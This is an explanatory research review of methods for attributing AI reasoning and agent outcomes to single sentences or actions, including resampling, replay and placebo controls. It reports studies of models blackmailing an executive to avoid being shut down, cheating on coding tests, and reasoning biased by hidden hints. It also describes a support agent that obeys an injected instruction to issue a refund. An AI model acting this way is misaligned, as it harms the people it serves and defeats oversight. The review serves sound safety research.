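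Self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest to remove. In all four models, their content disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. If natural logarithms are used, a divergence that small means the chance of any one outcome, including blackmail, changed by at most 2 to 4 percentage points. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, scored higher. Ordinary counterfactual importance had differed little between sentence types.

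Macar and colleagues also inserted survival sentences at various points in the reasoning, which barely changed the rate of blackmail. They conclude that these sentences look more like rationalizations than causes, and that the decision to blackmail comes from recognizing the leverage and forming a plan. They put it more strongly in the abstract of the conference version, calling the sentences "not a meaningful driver of blackmail".

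The filter makes the evidence about planning weaker than it looks. A rollout that ends in blackmail very probably contains a sentence like the plan, so discarding rollouts with such a sentence also discards blackmail. Planning sentences would therefore get a high score even if they merely accompanied the decision. They would also seem resilient, because a model that is still going to choose blackmail will keep writing the plan down. Plans probably do affect what these models do next, but the score doesn't show how much.

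The bias strengthens the result for survival sentences. If models that blackmail also talk more about survival, the filter should have inflated the score for these sentences, yet the score stayed near zero. A labeling rule should also have raised the score. GPT-4.1-mini had instructions to label a plan as self-preservation if the plan emphasized survival, so the category includes some plans as well.

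However, the filter compares new sentences with only one original sentence. "My primary goal is survival" and "Must prevent wipe at all costs" both express self-preservation, but an embedding model might not treat them as similar. A rollout could omit the first, contain the second, and still count as free of the idea. The experiment therefore tested whether any one statement about survival matters, when others may have remained in the reasoning. Discarding every rollout that contains a sentence labeled self-preservation would better test the whole category.

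Another limitation is that all 80 traces ended in blackmail. Some may have been nearly certain to end that way by the time the model mentioned survival, in which case removing the sentence couldn't have changed much. The scores, 0.001 to 0.003, are small enough to make this a real worry. Through chance alone, two sets of 100 rollouts from the same 50/50 distribution differ by a KL divergence of about 0.01 on average. So either the outcomes hardly varied around these sentences, or the calculation pooled far more than 100 rollouts. If the outcomes hardly varied, the result is weak evidence about runs in which the outcome was still uncertain. The sample also leaves out every trace in which a model wrote about survival and then accepted the shutdown.

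### Motives that don't appear in the reasoning

Removing a sentence about survival from the reasoning leaves the threat in the prompt. Alex's emails mention the wipe repeatedly, and the instructions tell the model to consider what its situation implies for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". A survival sentence may have no effect only because it repeats information already in the prompt. To find out whether the threat matters, an experimenter has to change the prompt.

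*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* describes such a test on three models, with 100 runs per condition. The original scenario combines the threat of replacement with a conflict between Alex's goal and the company's new direction. With both pressures, Gemma 3 12B blackmailed Kyle in 28% of runs, Ministral 8B in 18% and Llama 3.1 70B in 3%. None of the models did so with the goal conflict alone, and the rates were 0% or 1% with the threat alone.

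These models blackmailed only when there was a threat of shutdown. But removing the threat also removes the deadline and the decision that blackmail might reverse, leaving Alex with much less to demand from Kyle, so the result isn't quite evidence of a wish to survive.

The sequel, *From 8B to Frontier*, reports stronger evidence for a self-preservation motive. DeepSeek Chat blackmailed in 24% of runs when it was threatened but had no conflicting goal to protect, compared with 72% in the full scenario. The sequel concludes that self-preservation is a sufficient motive in this model. Macar and colleagues didn't test DeepSeek Chat, but finding the same near-zero scores in it would not contradict this result, because the threat in a prompt can cause blackmail even if the model's remarks about the threat add nothing.

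A cause can also act inside the network without appearing in the text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An early version of the model blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Artificially strengthening the desperation pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the pattern for calm lowered it. On coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, strengthening the desperation pattern made the model cheat more, in some cases while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Desperation isn't the same as a wish to survive, but resampling sentences would have trouble detecting an influence like this because there may be no sentence to remove.

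Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and say it isn't definitive about self-preservation, because their methods are black-box and examine only what the model writes. They still consider it suggestive, because a model working through a complex situation often has to write down its goals and conclusions to use them. That argument is reasonable for a long calculation, but it is less convincing here because the prompt already states the threat and the model doesn't need to work it out.

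Repeating the experiment on newer models would be difficult. In the tests reported in *From 8B to Frontier*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never blackmailed anyone, and resampling can't explain an outcome that never happens. Many closed models also provide only a summary of their reasoning, as *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* points out, so outside researchers can't cut the original reasoning and continue from it. Open-weight models avoid the second problem, and several still blackmail often. Other kinds of misconduct may give researchers more cases to study. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

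### Reasoning written under a hint, continued without it

In the blackmail experiment, Macar and colleagues changed the text but left its likely cause in the prompt. In another experiment, which they call transplant resampling, they kept the text and removed the cause.

The researchers tested DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The model answered each question 100 times on its own and 100 times with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they picked by hand one trace in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

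They then cut each trace after its first sentence, pasted that sentence into a prompt with the same question but no hint, and let the model finish 100 times. They did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end. In an example from *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an earlier write-up of the work, if the model picks the wrong answer 10% of the time when it starts from scratch and 30% when it continues from the first 8 sentences of a hinted trace, then those 8 sentences raise the rate by 20 percentage points.

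This is direct evidence of self-conditioning. In an ordinary run, a hint can affect the answer directly or through the reasoning, and we can't separate the two effects by reading the finished transcript. After the transplant, the hint is gone and the question is the same as in the baseline, so only the model's earlier sentences can explain the difference.

Those sentences had a large effect. As the researchers transplanted more of the trace, more continuations ended in the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no spike at any one sentence. This was also true within individual questions, so the smooth rise isn't just an average of jumps in different places. Du and colleagues found that most ordinary mistakes in thinking mode also built up gradually.

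But some of the rise is inevitable. Suppose a model answers B 30% of the time without a hint. If an experimenter cuts all its traces at some point and continues them, the average chance of B will still be 30%, because the traces heading for B and those heading elsewhere balance out. But if the experimenter keeps only the traces that ended in B, the chance has to rise from 30% at the start to nearly 100% once the model has nearly stated its answer. Macar and colleagues used only traces that ended in the hinted answer, so their curves had to rise too.

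This doesn't undermine the evidence for self-conditioning, because the transplanted text does change the answer, however the researchers chose it. It does mean that the curves overstate what the hint accomplished by way of the text. To measure that for the first i sentences, an experimenter would have to transplant hinted traces whatever their answers:

effect of the hint through the text = average of p(hinted answer | no hint, first i sentences of a hinted trace) − p(hinted answer | no hint)

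*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a small replication on a personal website, tested whether the effect extends to other models. In its reanalysis of 28 of the original questions, the share of hinted answers rose from 30% with no transplanted text to 99% with the whole trace. When two smaller models were given the same traces, the share rose from 29% to about 92% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had also learned from DeepSeek-R1, and from 31% to 77% in Qwen3-1.7B, which had different training.

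As a control, the replication also transplanted traces that the 14-billion-parameter model had written without a hint and that reached the right answer. These traces were about as influential as the hinted ones. They made the right answer 57 points more likely in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 48 points more likely in Qwen3-1.7B, while hinted traces made the hinted answer 63 and 47 points more likely. The smaller models therefore tended to follow the reasoning they were given, whether or not it had been written under a hint.

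On some questions, Qwen3-1.7B did resist transplanted reasoning that went against the answer it already tended to give, whether or not that reasoning was correct. On 7 of 35 questions, it mostly rejected the hinted reasoning and followed the correct reasoning. Without transplanted text, it had picked the hinted answer to those questions only 1% of the time and the right answer 49% of the time. On 6 others, it followed the hinted reasoning and mostly rejected the correct reasoning. Without transplanted text, it had picked the hinted answer to those questions 34% of the time and the right answer 5% of the time.

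The replication also found that the 47 entries in the original data cover only 38 distinct questions, so the sample is a little smaller than it appears. A hint worked on each of these questions, but hints usually don't work. Macar and colleagues cite earlier research in which over 80% of hints failed to change a model's answer.

### Biased reasoning or a cover story

Other evidence links the hint to particular changes in the reasoning. The earlier write-up reports that the sentences that most promoted the hinted answer were generally the ones the hint had made most likely. The word "Wait", which these models often produce before rechecking their reasoning, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. A simple classifier using only word frequencies could tell hinted from unhinted traces with 65% to 75% accuracy.

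Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". A model makes many small choices as it reasons, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the hint shifts each one slightly toward the hinted answer. A sentence that favors that answer might go from a 5% chance of appearing to 10%. The researchers suspect that most shifts are about this small but haven't tested this systematically. If they're right, the model could have written almost any of these sentences without a hint. This would explain why the transplanted text was so effective, while single sentences pasted into blackmail reasoning from other contexts had little effect.

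They take the results to mean that hinted reasoning is mostly genuine but biased, rather than a rationalization of an answer the model had already chosen. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also defend such reasoning, arguing that a trace that omits a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. In their tests on Llama-3 and Gemma-3, many of the traces that had failed for not mentioning a hint counted as faithful by other measures, including more than half of them in some models.

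The transplant experiment can't distinguish between the two accounts, because a good cover story for answer B would also persuade a model that had never seen the hint. In the informal tests described in the earlier write-up, even frontier models often accepted the hinted reasoning, although they could easily answer the question on their own. The experiment therefore shows that the text is enough to change the answer, but not that the text changed it in the original run, where the model could also read the hint. Putting unhinted reasoning into a prompt that contains the hint would help by measuring how much the hint changes the answer without the hinted reasoning.

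The high failure rate of hints is a better argument for the biased-reasoning account. If a model simply adopted the hinted answer and then justified it, hints should succeed more often. But the transplanted traces all come from the minority of cases in which the hint succeeded, and in those cases the model may have adopted the answer at the start.

Whichever account is right, removing the source of a bias doesn't remove its effects from text the model has already written. If an agent has reasoned for a while under a misleading instruction, deleting the instruction and letting the agent continue from its own notes may leave much of the damage in place. These were multiple-choice questions, though, so the text only had to influence a short answer. An agent's run is much longer, and the results of its actions give it chances to correct course.

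## Attributing an agent's outcome to one action when later actions are redrawn

When an agent issues a refund, a record of the refund stays in its context and money leaves an account. Either change can affect what the agent does next, whereas a sentence of reasoning changes only the context. To measure the effect of one action, an experimenter therefore has to restore both the context and the environment to their state before that action, then resume the run.

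*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with an embedded instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. A developer can read the full log and still not know which step to fix. Shah argues that blaming the refund call is a mistake, because the call only carried out a decision made in the previous step.

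### Restoring a run and continuing it

Two common ways to return a run to an earlier point are to load a saved snapshot of the environment and to execute the recorded actions again from the beginning. Either way, the conversation and the environment have to go back to the same point. Otherwise, the database may contain, for example, a refund that the agent made but that no longer appears in its conversation. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both for agents in practical use and lets them keep information from abandoned attempts. An experiment has to leave that information out, since it would change what the agent does next.

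A restored state can look perfect and still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tool calls sometimes fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no model added randomness of its own. The restored copies matched the saved states exactly, but their continuations differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Five copies of the same snapshot always agreed with each other, so only a comparison with the original run revealed the fault. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the position as well, all 24 states matched. (The final grade was the same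 in every case, because the script retried failed calls until they worked.)

After restoring the run, the experimenter changes one thing and lets the agent continue. Shah defines five such interventions. Applied to the support agent, they are:

- Redraw an action: have the same model decide again whether to refund.
- Force an action: make the agent decline the refund.
- Change an observation: have the order lookup return a different result.
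- Edit the context: remove the embedded instruction from the customer's message.
- Swap the model: let a different model take over from that step.

The experimenter repeats the continuation many times and compares the outcomes with what happened originally.

Redrawing an action, like resampling a sentence, has the advantage that every new action is one the model could plausibly have taken. Other methods force a particular action. *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, replaces a step in a failed run, executes everything after it again, and looks for the smallest change that turns failure into success. Such a change shows that the run could have been saved at that step, but not how likely the model was to save it.

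### A step with no influence that looks decisive

Redrawing one step also redraws every step after it. Shah points out that an early, irrelevant step can appear to matter because redrawing it gives the agent another chance at the later step that does affect the outcome.

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows how bad this can get with an artificial run of four steps. Each step is a choice between 0 and 1:

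a₁ = 0 or 1 with equal probability (no effect on anything)

a₂ = 0 or 1 with equal probability (a retrieval)

a₃ = 0 or 1 with equal probability (no effect on anything)

a₄ = a₂ with probability q = 0.9, and the opposite of a₂ otherwise (a tool call that acts on the retrieval)

outcome = w × a₂ + (1 − w) × a₄, with w = 0.5

In the observed run, the four choices were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1. If the experimenter redraws from step 1 onward, the retrieval and the tool call are each 1 half the time, and the average outcome is 0.50. The measured effect of step 1 is therefore 0.50 − 1 = −0.50. Redrawing from the retrieval onward gives the same average, so the retrieval, which decides most of the outcome, gets the same score as step 1, which has no effect on it.

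More rollouts won't separate them, because Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain. This happens because the comparison is with a single observed outcome. The chain produces 0.50 on average from the start, but the observed run happened to produce 1, and the score for step 1 measures only that luck. Investigators of real failures have the same problem in reverse, because they choose runs that failed, and restarting such a run from almost any point will tend to look like an improvement.

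### Three remedies on the same chain

Shah's remedy is to find the "point of commitment", the latest step at which redrawing still has an effect distinguishable from zero. In Mahale's chain, that step is the tool call. If the retrieval stays at 1, the redrawn tool call is 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, so the average outcome is 0.95 and the effect is −0.05.

This answer conflicts with Shah's own example. Shah wants to blame the decision, but if the refund call followed it 90% of the time, the rule would pick the call as the point of commitment. If the call always followed the decision, redrawing the call would change nothing, and the rule would correctly pick the decision. The rule is also sensitive to sample size. With 20 rollouts, the standard error of the −0.05 is about 0.03, so the tool call could easily miss the cutoff. The rule might then pick step 3, which does nothing but also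 scores −0.05.

A second remedy is to reuse the original run's random numbers. Software draws a random number whenever it picks an action, so if it reuses those numbers after the redrawn step, a later action changes only if the intervention changes the model's probabilities for that action. In the observed run, the tool call's number was 0.77, and any number below 0.9 makes the tool call copy the retrieval. Redrawing the retrieval therefore changes both together, and the average outcome is 0.50, an effect of −0.50. Redrawing step 1 or step 3 now changes nothing, so both score 0.

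The third remedy keeps fresh random numbers but changes the baseline. One set of rollouts redraws the step and everything after it, while the other keeps the original action and redraws only the later steps, so both sets include the random variation from those later steps. The average outcome is 0.95 when the retrieval stays at 1 and 0.50 when it is redrawn, a difference of −0.45.

| Step | Average after redrawing it | Average after keeping it | Redrawn minus observed outcome | With fixed random numbers | Redrawn minus kept |
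|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No effect | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Retrieval | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| 3. No effect | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Tool call | 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Keeping a step and redrawing everything after it is the same as redrawing from the next step, so the average after keeping a step equals the average after redrawing the one below it in the table. An experimenter therefore needs only one batch of rollouts per step. For the same reason, the differences in the last column add up to −0.50, the gap between the observed outcome and a fresh run. These differences are the advantages that Du and colleagues measured for reasoning steps, with the sign reversed.

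The −0.50 and the −0.45 for the retrieval are both correct, but the first, from fixed random numbers, describes this particular run, and the second, from the kept-action comparison, describes what the same choice would do on average. With fixed random numbers, the effect is −0.50 in the 90% of cases where the tool call's number makes it copy the retrieval and 0 otherwise, which averages to −0.45. Both figures understate the effect of changing the retrieval from 1 to 0, because half of the redraws pick 1 again. Forcing the retrieval to 0 would change the average outcome by −0.90. Counterfactual importance handles the same problem in sentences by counting only redraws with a different meaning.

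Mahale compared Shah's rule with fixed random numbers on 60 runs of the chain. Shah's rule selected the tool call in every run, but the retrieval had the largest effect under fixed numbers in 52 of them. Mahale doesn't think either result is wrong, since the rule identifies where the outcome became inevitable and the fixed-number effect shows whose choice made the difference. "The step that caused the failure" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which of these they mean.

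### Reusing random numbers with real models

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) showed how to reuse the random numbers behind a model's text to generate what it would have written after a change. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, applied this method to agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. They paired each original run with a second run, redrawing the agent's choice at one turn and reusing the original random numbers at every later turn. The difference between the two outcomes estimates the quantity in the table's last column, with the opposite sign and less noise.

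To check its accuracy, they estimated the true effects of 1,036 decisions using 128 rollouts for each. Among decisions with more than a negligible effect, the twins gave the wrong sign 6.9% of the time. The error rate was 21.7% for an earlier method that used fresh random numbers and 20.4% for their own method with sharing turned off.

It is difficult to keep the random numbers aligned between the old and new runs. If the new search query is three words longer than the old one, a single stream of random numbers will be misaligned for the rest of the run. With one stream per run, 14.8% of the signs were wrong. Surio and colleagues solved this by tying each random number to a turn, a line and a position within the line.

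Even aligned numbers lose their effect as the texts diverge, because the same number can select a different token once the model's probabilities have changed. Mahale calculated how often two invented distributions would produce the same token if they differed by 18 percentage points in total. With the best possible method of sharing randomness, the tokens would match 82% of the time. With a simpler and more common method, they would match at best 63% of the time for a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and in the worst case less than 1% of the time for a vocabulary of 100,000. In Surio and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between the twins' outcomes was 0.72 for decisions that hardly mattered but only 0.21 for the most consequential ones. Shared randomness therefore helps mainly by keeping unimportant steps from looking important.

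### Placebo replay on failed runs

A placebo replay puts the original action back through the same procedure to show how often the outcome would have changed anyway. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives strong evidence that agent research needs this control. It compared ways of fixing failed runs by teams of agents on long web tasks. Running the task again without guidance fixed 6.90% of the failures, while feedback from a critic model fixed 3.73%. In one accepted rerun, the agents gave the right figure but acknowledged that it came from general historical patterns and not from the evidence the task required. A method that appears to repair a few percent of failures may therefore have repaired none of them.

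Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built the placebo into a benchmark. A model reads the full record of another agent's failed run, picks one step and proposes a single replacement action. The software restores the environment by executing the earlier actions again, checks that every result matches the original byte for byte, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue by itself. The score is

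causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after replaying the original action at the same step

with five continuations on each side. The second term is the kept-action average from Mahale's chain. The first term is different, because the new action comes from another model and not from a redraw. To stop that model from slipping instructions to the agent, the software discards free-text fields such as the reason for a refund.

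The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they handled refunds, product recalls and stock corrections. Canale and Soulis wanted failures that a simple restart wouldn't fix. They kept a failed run only if the agent had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded at most once in five tries when restarted from its first irreversible action. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps. Restarts from that action succeeded 3.5% of the time on average.

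As a check, they also replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time without any correction. Subtracting this placebo left a score of −0.6 points. The placebo success rate probably rose from 3.5% to 27.7% because many of the random steps came before the first irreversible action, when the agent still had most of its decisions to remake. Whatever the reason, the chance of spontaneous recovery depends heavily on the step, so a placebo has to use the same step as the intervention.

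The 13 models tested scored between +32.3 and +51.3 points, and none of the 78 pairwise differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five failures that no model could repair. So for roughly half of these failures, changing a single action was enough to change how the rest of the run went, and chance doesn't explain the change.

In one run, an agent was supposed to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its only error was a missing or incomplete email at step 43. Nine of the 13 models replaced that email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of its five continuations, compared with one in five under the placebo, which kept the original email. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times. It succeeded in three of five under the placebo for that step, which kept the original refund but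 let the agent write the email again. Comparing the two placebos therefore estimates the effect of redrawing the email. Five continuations are too few to trust the difference, but researchers who run placebos at neighboring steps can make this comparison without extra runs.

A successful repair doesn't identify where a failure began. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, an experimenter can fix the run at either step. Whether an early correction lasts also depends on the later steps. In a second test, models monitored runs live and could replace one action, always just before an irreversible one. GPT-6.1 Sol's effect on the 62 failing runs fell from +45.2 points when it diagnosed them afterward to +30.6 when it monitored them live. In 81% of its live interventions on these runs, it had the agent read a document or record, compared with 41% to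 48% for the other models, and it tended to intervene early. As Canale and Soulis note, the agent still makes the later decision after reading, and can repeat the same mistake.

### Direct and mediated effects

For an action, as for a sentence, the total effect includes any changes in the later steps, while the direct effect leaves them out. The difference is the mediated effect:

direct effect = average outcome with the step redrawn and later actions held fixed − observed outcome

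mediated effect = total effect − direct effect

On the chain, redrawing the retrieval while holding the tool call at 1 gives an average of 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. With fixed random numbers, the total effect is −0.50, so the mediated effect is also −0.25. The mediated effect is usually the interesting part for a study of self-conditioning, because it includes the agent's reactions to its own earlier action.

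Holding later actions fixed creates a situation the agent might almost never produce. When the redrawn retrieval is 0, the tool call would have been 1 only 10% of the time. With a real agent, the edited history could contain a refund for an order the agent never looked up. Mahale recommends reporting how likely the fixed actions were after the change, and treating the mediated effect as a rough bound when those actions were unlikely.

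The mediated effect divided by the total also can't be read as a share when the direct and mediated effects have opposite signs. For example, a retrieval might support approving a loan but also prompt a later check that raises a flag. In Mahale's example of this kind, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, so the total is +0.30 and the mediated "share" would be 133%.

The mediated effect has two parts, because an action changes both the agent's later behavior and the world that behavior acts on. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separated these parts in a simulation of a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis (*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*). In one failed treatment, overriding the assistant at step 10 would have given an 82% chance of success. They attributed 45.6% of that effect to how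 the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterward, and 54.4% to changes in the patient's condition.

For language model agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest restoring the environment exactly and editing only the history that the agent reads. This isolates the effect of what the agent sees. But if the original action damaged the environment, a cleaned-up history will no longer match the environment's state.

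### Steps that score zero

With fixed random numbers, a step that has no effect always scores exactly zero, but a step that has an effect can also score zero. On about one run in ten of Mahale's chain, the tool call's random number is 0.9 or higher and the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval. One of the two is then 1 and the other is 0, so the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval is, and redrawing the retrieval with the same random numbers doesn't change it. The retrieval still has a direct effect of size 0.25 on those runs, but the tool call cancels it in the total.

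The kept-action comparison does detect the retrieval's influence on these runs. If the retrieval was 1 and the tool call was 0, redrawing the retrieval still lowers the average outcome by 0.45 compared with keeping it, while redrawing the tool call raises the average by 0.45. But if the outcome were 4/9 of the retrieval minus 5/9 of the tool call, the retrieval's direct and mediated effects would cancel on average, and this comparison would miss the retrieval's influence too.

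A more common reason for a zero is that the model always makes the same choice. If q were 1, the tool call would copy the retrieval every time, so redrawing it would never produce a different action. The tool call would score zero on every measure in the table, even though it contributes half of the outcome. Mahale calls such a zero "the absence of a measurement" and recommends reporting how often a redraw changes the action. Even when a model picks the alternative 1% of the time, 100 redraws have a 37% chance of missing it.

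Training makes this problem worse because redrawn choices repeat the original more often. During Surio and colleagues' training, the share that matched it token for token rose from 5.2% to 29.4%. A well-trained agent might commit to its goal in the same way at the start of every run, and redrawing would then give no evidence about whether that commitment keeps it working toward the goal.

The experimenter can instead force a different action, though the agent might never have taken it. In the failures from Canale and Soulis' benchmark, agents that continued from their first irreversible action and redrew every later choice succeeded 3.5% of the time. Replacing that action with a well-chosen one from another model raised success by up to 51 points.

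### Failures that take two mistakes

Suppose a payment goes wrong only if an agent misreads an invoice and also skips the final check. Doing either step correctly would have prevented the failure, so it isn't obvious how to divide the responsibility between them.

Shah tested this case on an artificial run in which two steps both had to go wrong and a third was irrelevant. The published total of 0.91 implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. In the observed run, both went wrong. The chance of failure is then:

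- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if the experimenter redraws both steps
- 0.30 if the experimenter keeps one mistake and redraws the other step
- 1.00 if the experimenter keeps both mistakes

Keeping both mistakes instead of redrawing both steps raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 1.00, a difference of 0.91. If we measure each step's contribution while keeping the other mistake, each gets 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70, for a total of 1.40. If we redraw the other step instead, each gets 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, for a total of only 0.42. The kept-action comparison from the chain gives the right total, but it assigns 0.21 to the earlier mistake and 0.70 to the later one, solely because of their order.

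The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a step's contribution over every order in which the experimenter could put the original actions back. With two steps there are two orders, so each step gets

½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1.00 − 0.30) = 0.455

which divides the 0.91 equally. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that mattered and about 0 for the third.

The calculation is harder to interpret for a real agent because some of the orders keep a late action while redrawing the early ones that led to it. This can produce the same mismatched histories as holding later actions fixed. A run of n steps also has 2ⁿ combinations of kept and redrawn steps, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ for a run of 66, so Shah's program samples the orders at random.

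### Limits outside the laboratory

The methods so far assume that an experimenter can rerun the agent without consequences, but restoring a snapshot doesn't undo a real payment. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns that an agent tends to write slightly different requests after a restore, so an outside service may treat a repeated payment as a new one and pay twice. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back. Shah used mock tools to avoid real side effects. Mahale proposes labeling every tool as safe or unsafe to rerun, and having replay software block the unsafe ones and record each blocked call.

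A different problem is that model servers can return different outputs for identical requests. They process requests from many users in batches, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to changes in batch size, which alter the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. Mahale reports that in the lab's test, 1,000 requests with the same prompt and no deliberate randomness produced 80 different texts. People who run their own models can avoid this with software such as that described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), but customers of a hosted model usually can't. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to a hosted model with the same seed, none of the four responses they could compare matched the original, while all 34 matched on a server they controlled.

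Without a reproducible server, reusing random numbers no longer guarantees that an irrelevant step scores exactly zero. The kept-action comparison and the placebo replay still work, because the server's randomness affects both sides of each comparison equally and more rollouts will average it out.

The methods have also had little testing on agents like those in use. Shah validated the attribution estimates on two artificial runs. Mahale published a plan for an experiment on a live system but did not have access to one. Surio and colleagues used real models and checked their results against large numbers of rollouts, but their runs had at most eight searches. Canale and Soulis used much longer runs, but all took place in one simulated company, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. They found only 3 systematic failures in 210 first attempts by a stronger agent, and that agent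 recovered from each at least 60% of the time when restarted.

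## How many samples these measurements need and what they cost

Canale and Soulis ran five continuations on each side of their comparisons, while Bogdan and colleagues ran 100. Whether either number is enough depends on how small an effect the experimenter wants to detect. Each additional continuation requires generating the rest of the run again.

### The cost of testing every sentence

The average trace that Bogdan and colleagues studied had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. A rollout from the first sentence has to generate the whole trace again, and a rollout from the last sentence hardly anything, so the average rollout generates about half the trace, or 2,104 tokens. The cost of one trace is then

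144 sentences × 100 rollouts × 2,104 tokens ≈ 30 million tokens

This is an estimate, not a published figure. It assumes that rollouts are as long as the original and that the experimenter samples at every sentence. Under the same assumptions, the 20 traces in the main experiment would take about 600 million tokens. The number of tokens grows with the square of the trace's length, because a trace twice as long has twice as many sentences to test and needs rollouts twice as long.

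Resampling can use fewer tokens if it stops once the answer has settled. Bogdan and colleagues treat a trace as converged when more than 98% of rollouts give the same answer, and they analyze only the sentences before that point. Their trace about the base-16 number converged after 74 sentences. Stopping there in a trace of 144 sentences would save only about a quarter of the tokens, because the earliest rollouts are the longest.

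Reusing computation also saves time. To continue from a cut, a model has to process the text before it, which adds up to another 30 million tokens if each rollout does this separately. Software can instead store the result, share it among all 100 rollouts, and extend it when the cut moves one sentence later, so the model processes the original trace only once. This doesn't reduce the 30 million generated tokens, which take longer because the model produces them one at a time.

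Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is how much computation it takes, and they suggest choosing more carefully where to sample. For example, an experimenter could start by resampling at every tenth sentence, which would take about 3 million tokens, and then fill in the gaps where the outcomes changed. But a jump up and a jump down between two sampled sentences could cancel out, and the experimenter would miss both.

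### What 100 rollouts can detect

Suppose half of all rollouts from some point end correctly. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a measured share, is

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n ) = √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 ) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. A sentence's effect is the difference between two such shares, and its standard error is about 7 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly this many rollouts on each side:

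n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With p at 50%, and the same assumptions about length as before, the requirements are:

| True difference | Rollouts on each side | Generated tokens to test a whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 98 | 30 million |
| 10 points | 392 | 120 million |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 480 million |
| 2 points | 9,810 | 3 billion |

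A hundred rollouts per sentence are therefore about right for finding 20-point effects but far too few for 5-point ones. Measuring counterfactual importance takes more rollouts, because it uses only the redraws that differ in meaning from the original sentence. If only 10 of 100 redraws differ, those 10 alone contribute a standard error of 16 points to the comparison.

The top-ranked sentence in a trace will tend to look more important than it is, because it is chosen for having the largest measured difference. If the success rate stayed near 50% throughout and no sentence had any effect, the largest of the 144 measured differences would still be around 20 points. Running fresh rollouts at that sentence alone corrects for this. Even 1,570 rollouts on each side would take only about 6.6 million tokens for a sentence in the middle of the trace.

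### Why small KL divergences are hard to interpret

Averaging many measurements cancels out chance errors in a difference between percentages, but not in a KL divergence. Suppose two batches of 100 rollouts come from the same evenly split yes/no distribution, and the first happens to contain 53 yeses and the second 46. The difference is +7 points. If the counts were swapped, it would be −7 points, and the two would average to zero. The KL divergence is about 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) either way, so the average is also about 0.01.

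For K possible outcomes, with n rollouts on one side and m on the other, the average divergence produced by chance alone is approximately

(K − 1)/2 × (1/n + 1/m)

With two outcomes and 100 rollouts on each side, this gives 0.01. If only 10 redraws pass the filter, it rises to 0.055. The approximation works best when no outcome is very rare. A real shift from 50% to 57% also has a divergence of about 0.01, so a single score of that size could reflect a modest effect or no effect.

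Bogdan and colleagues describe no correction for this bias, so their scores probably include some of it. Macar and colleagues report scores of 0.001 to 0.003 for self-preservation sentences, which are lower than chance should produce. The gap may be wider than the yes/no example suggests, because their judge model sorted responses into six categories. If all six were common, chance alone would make two batches of 100 differ by about 0.05 on average.

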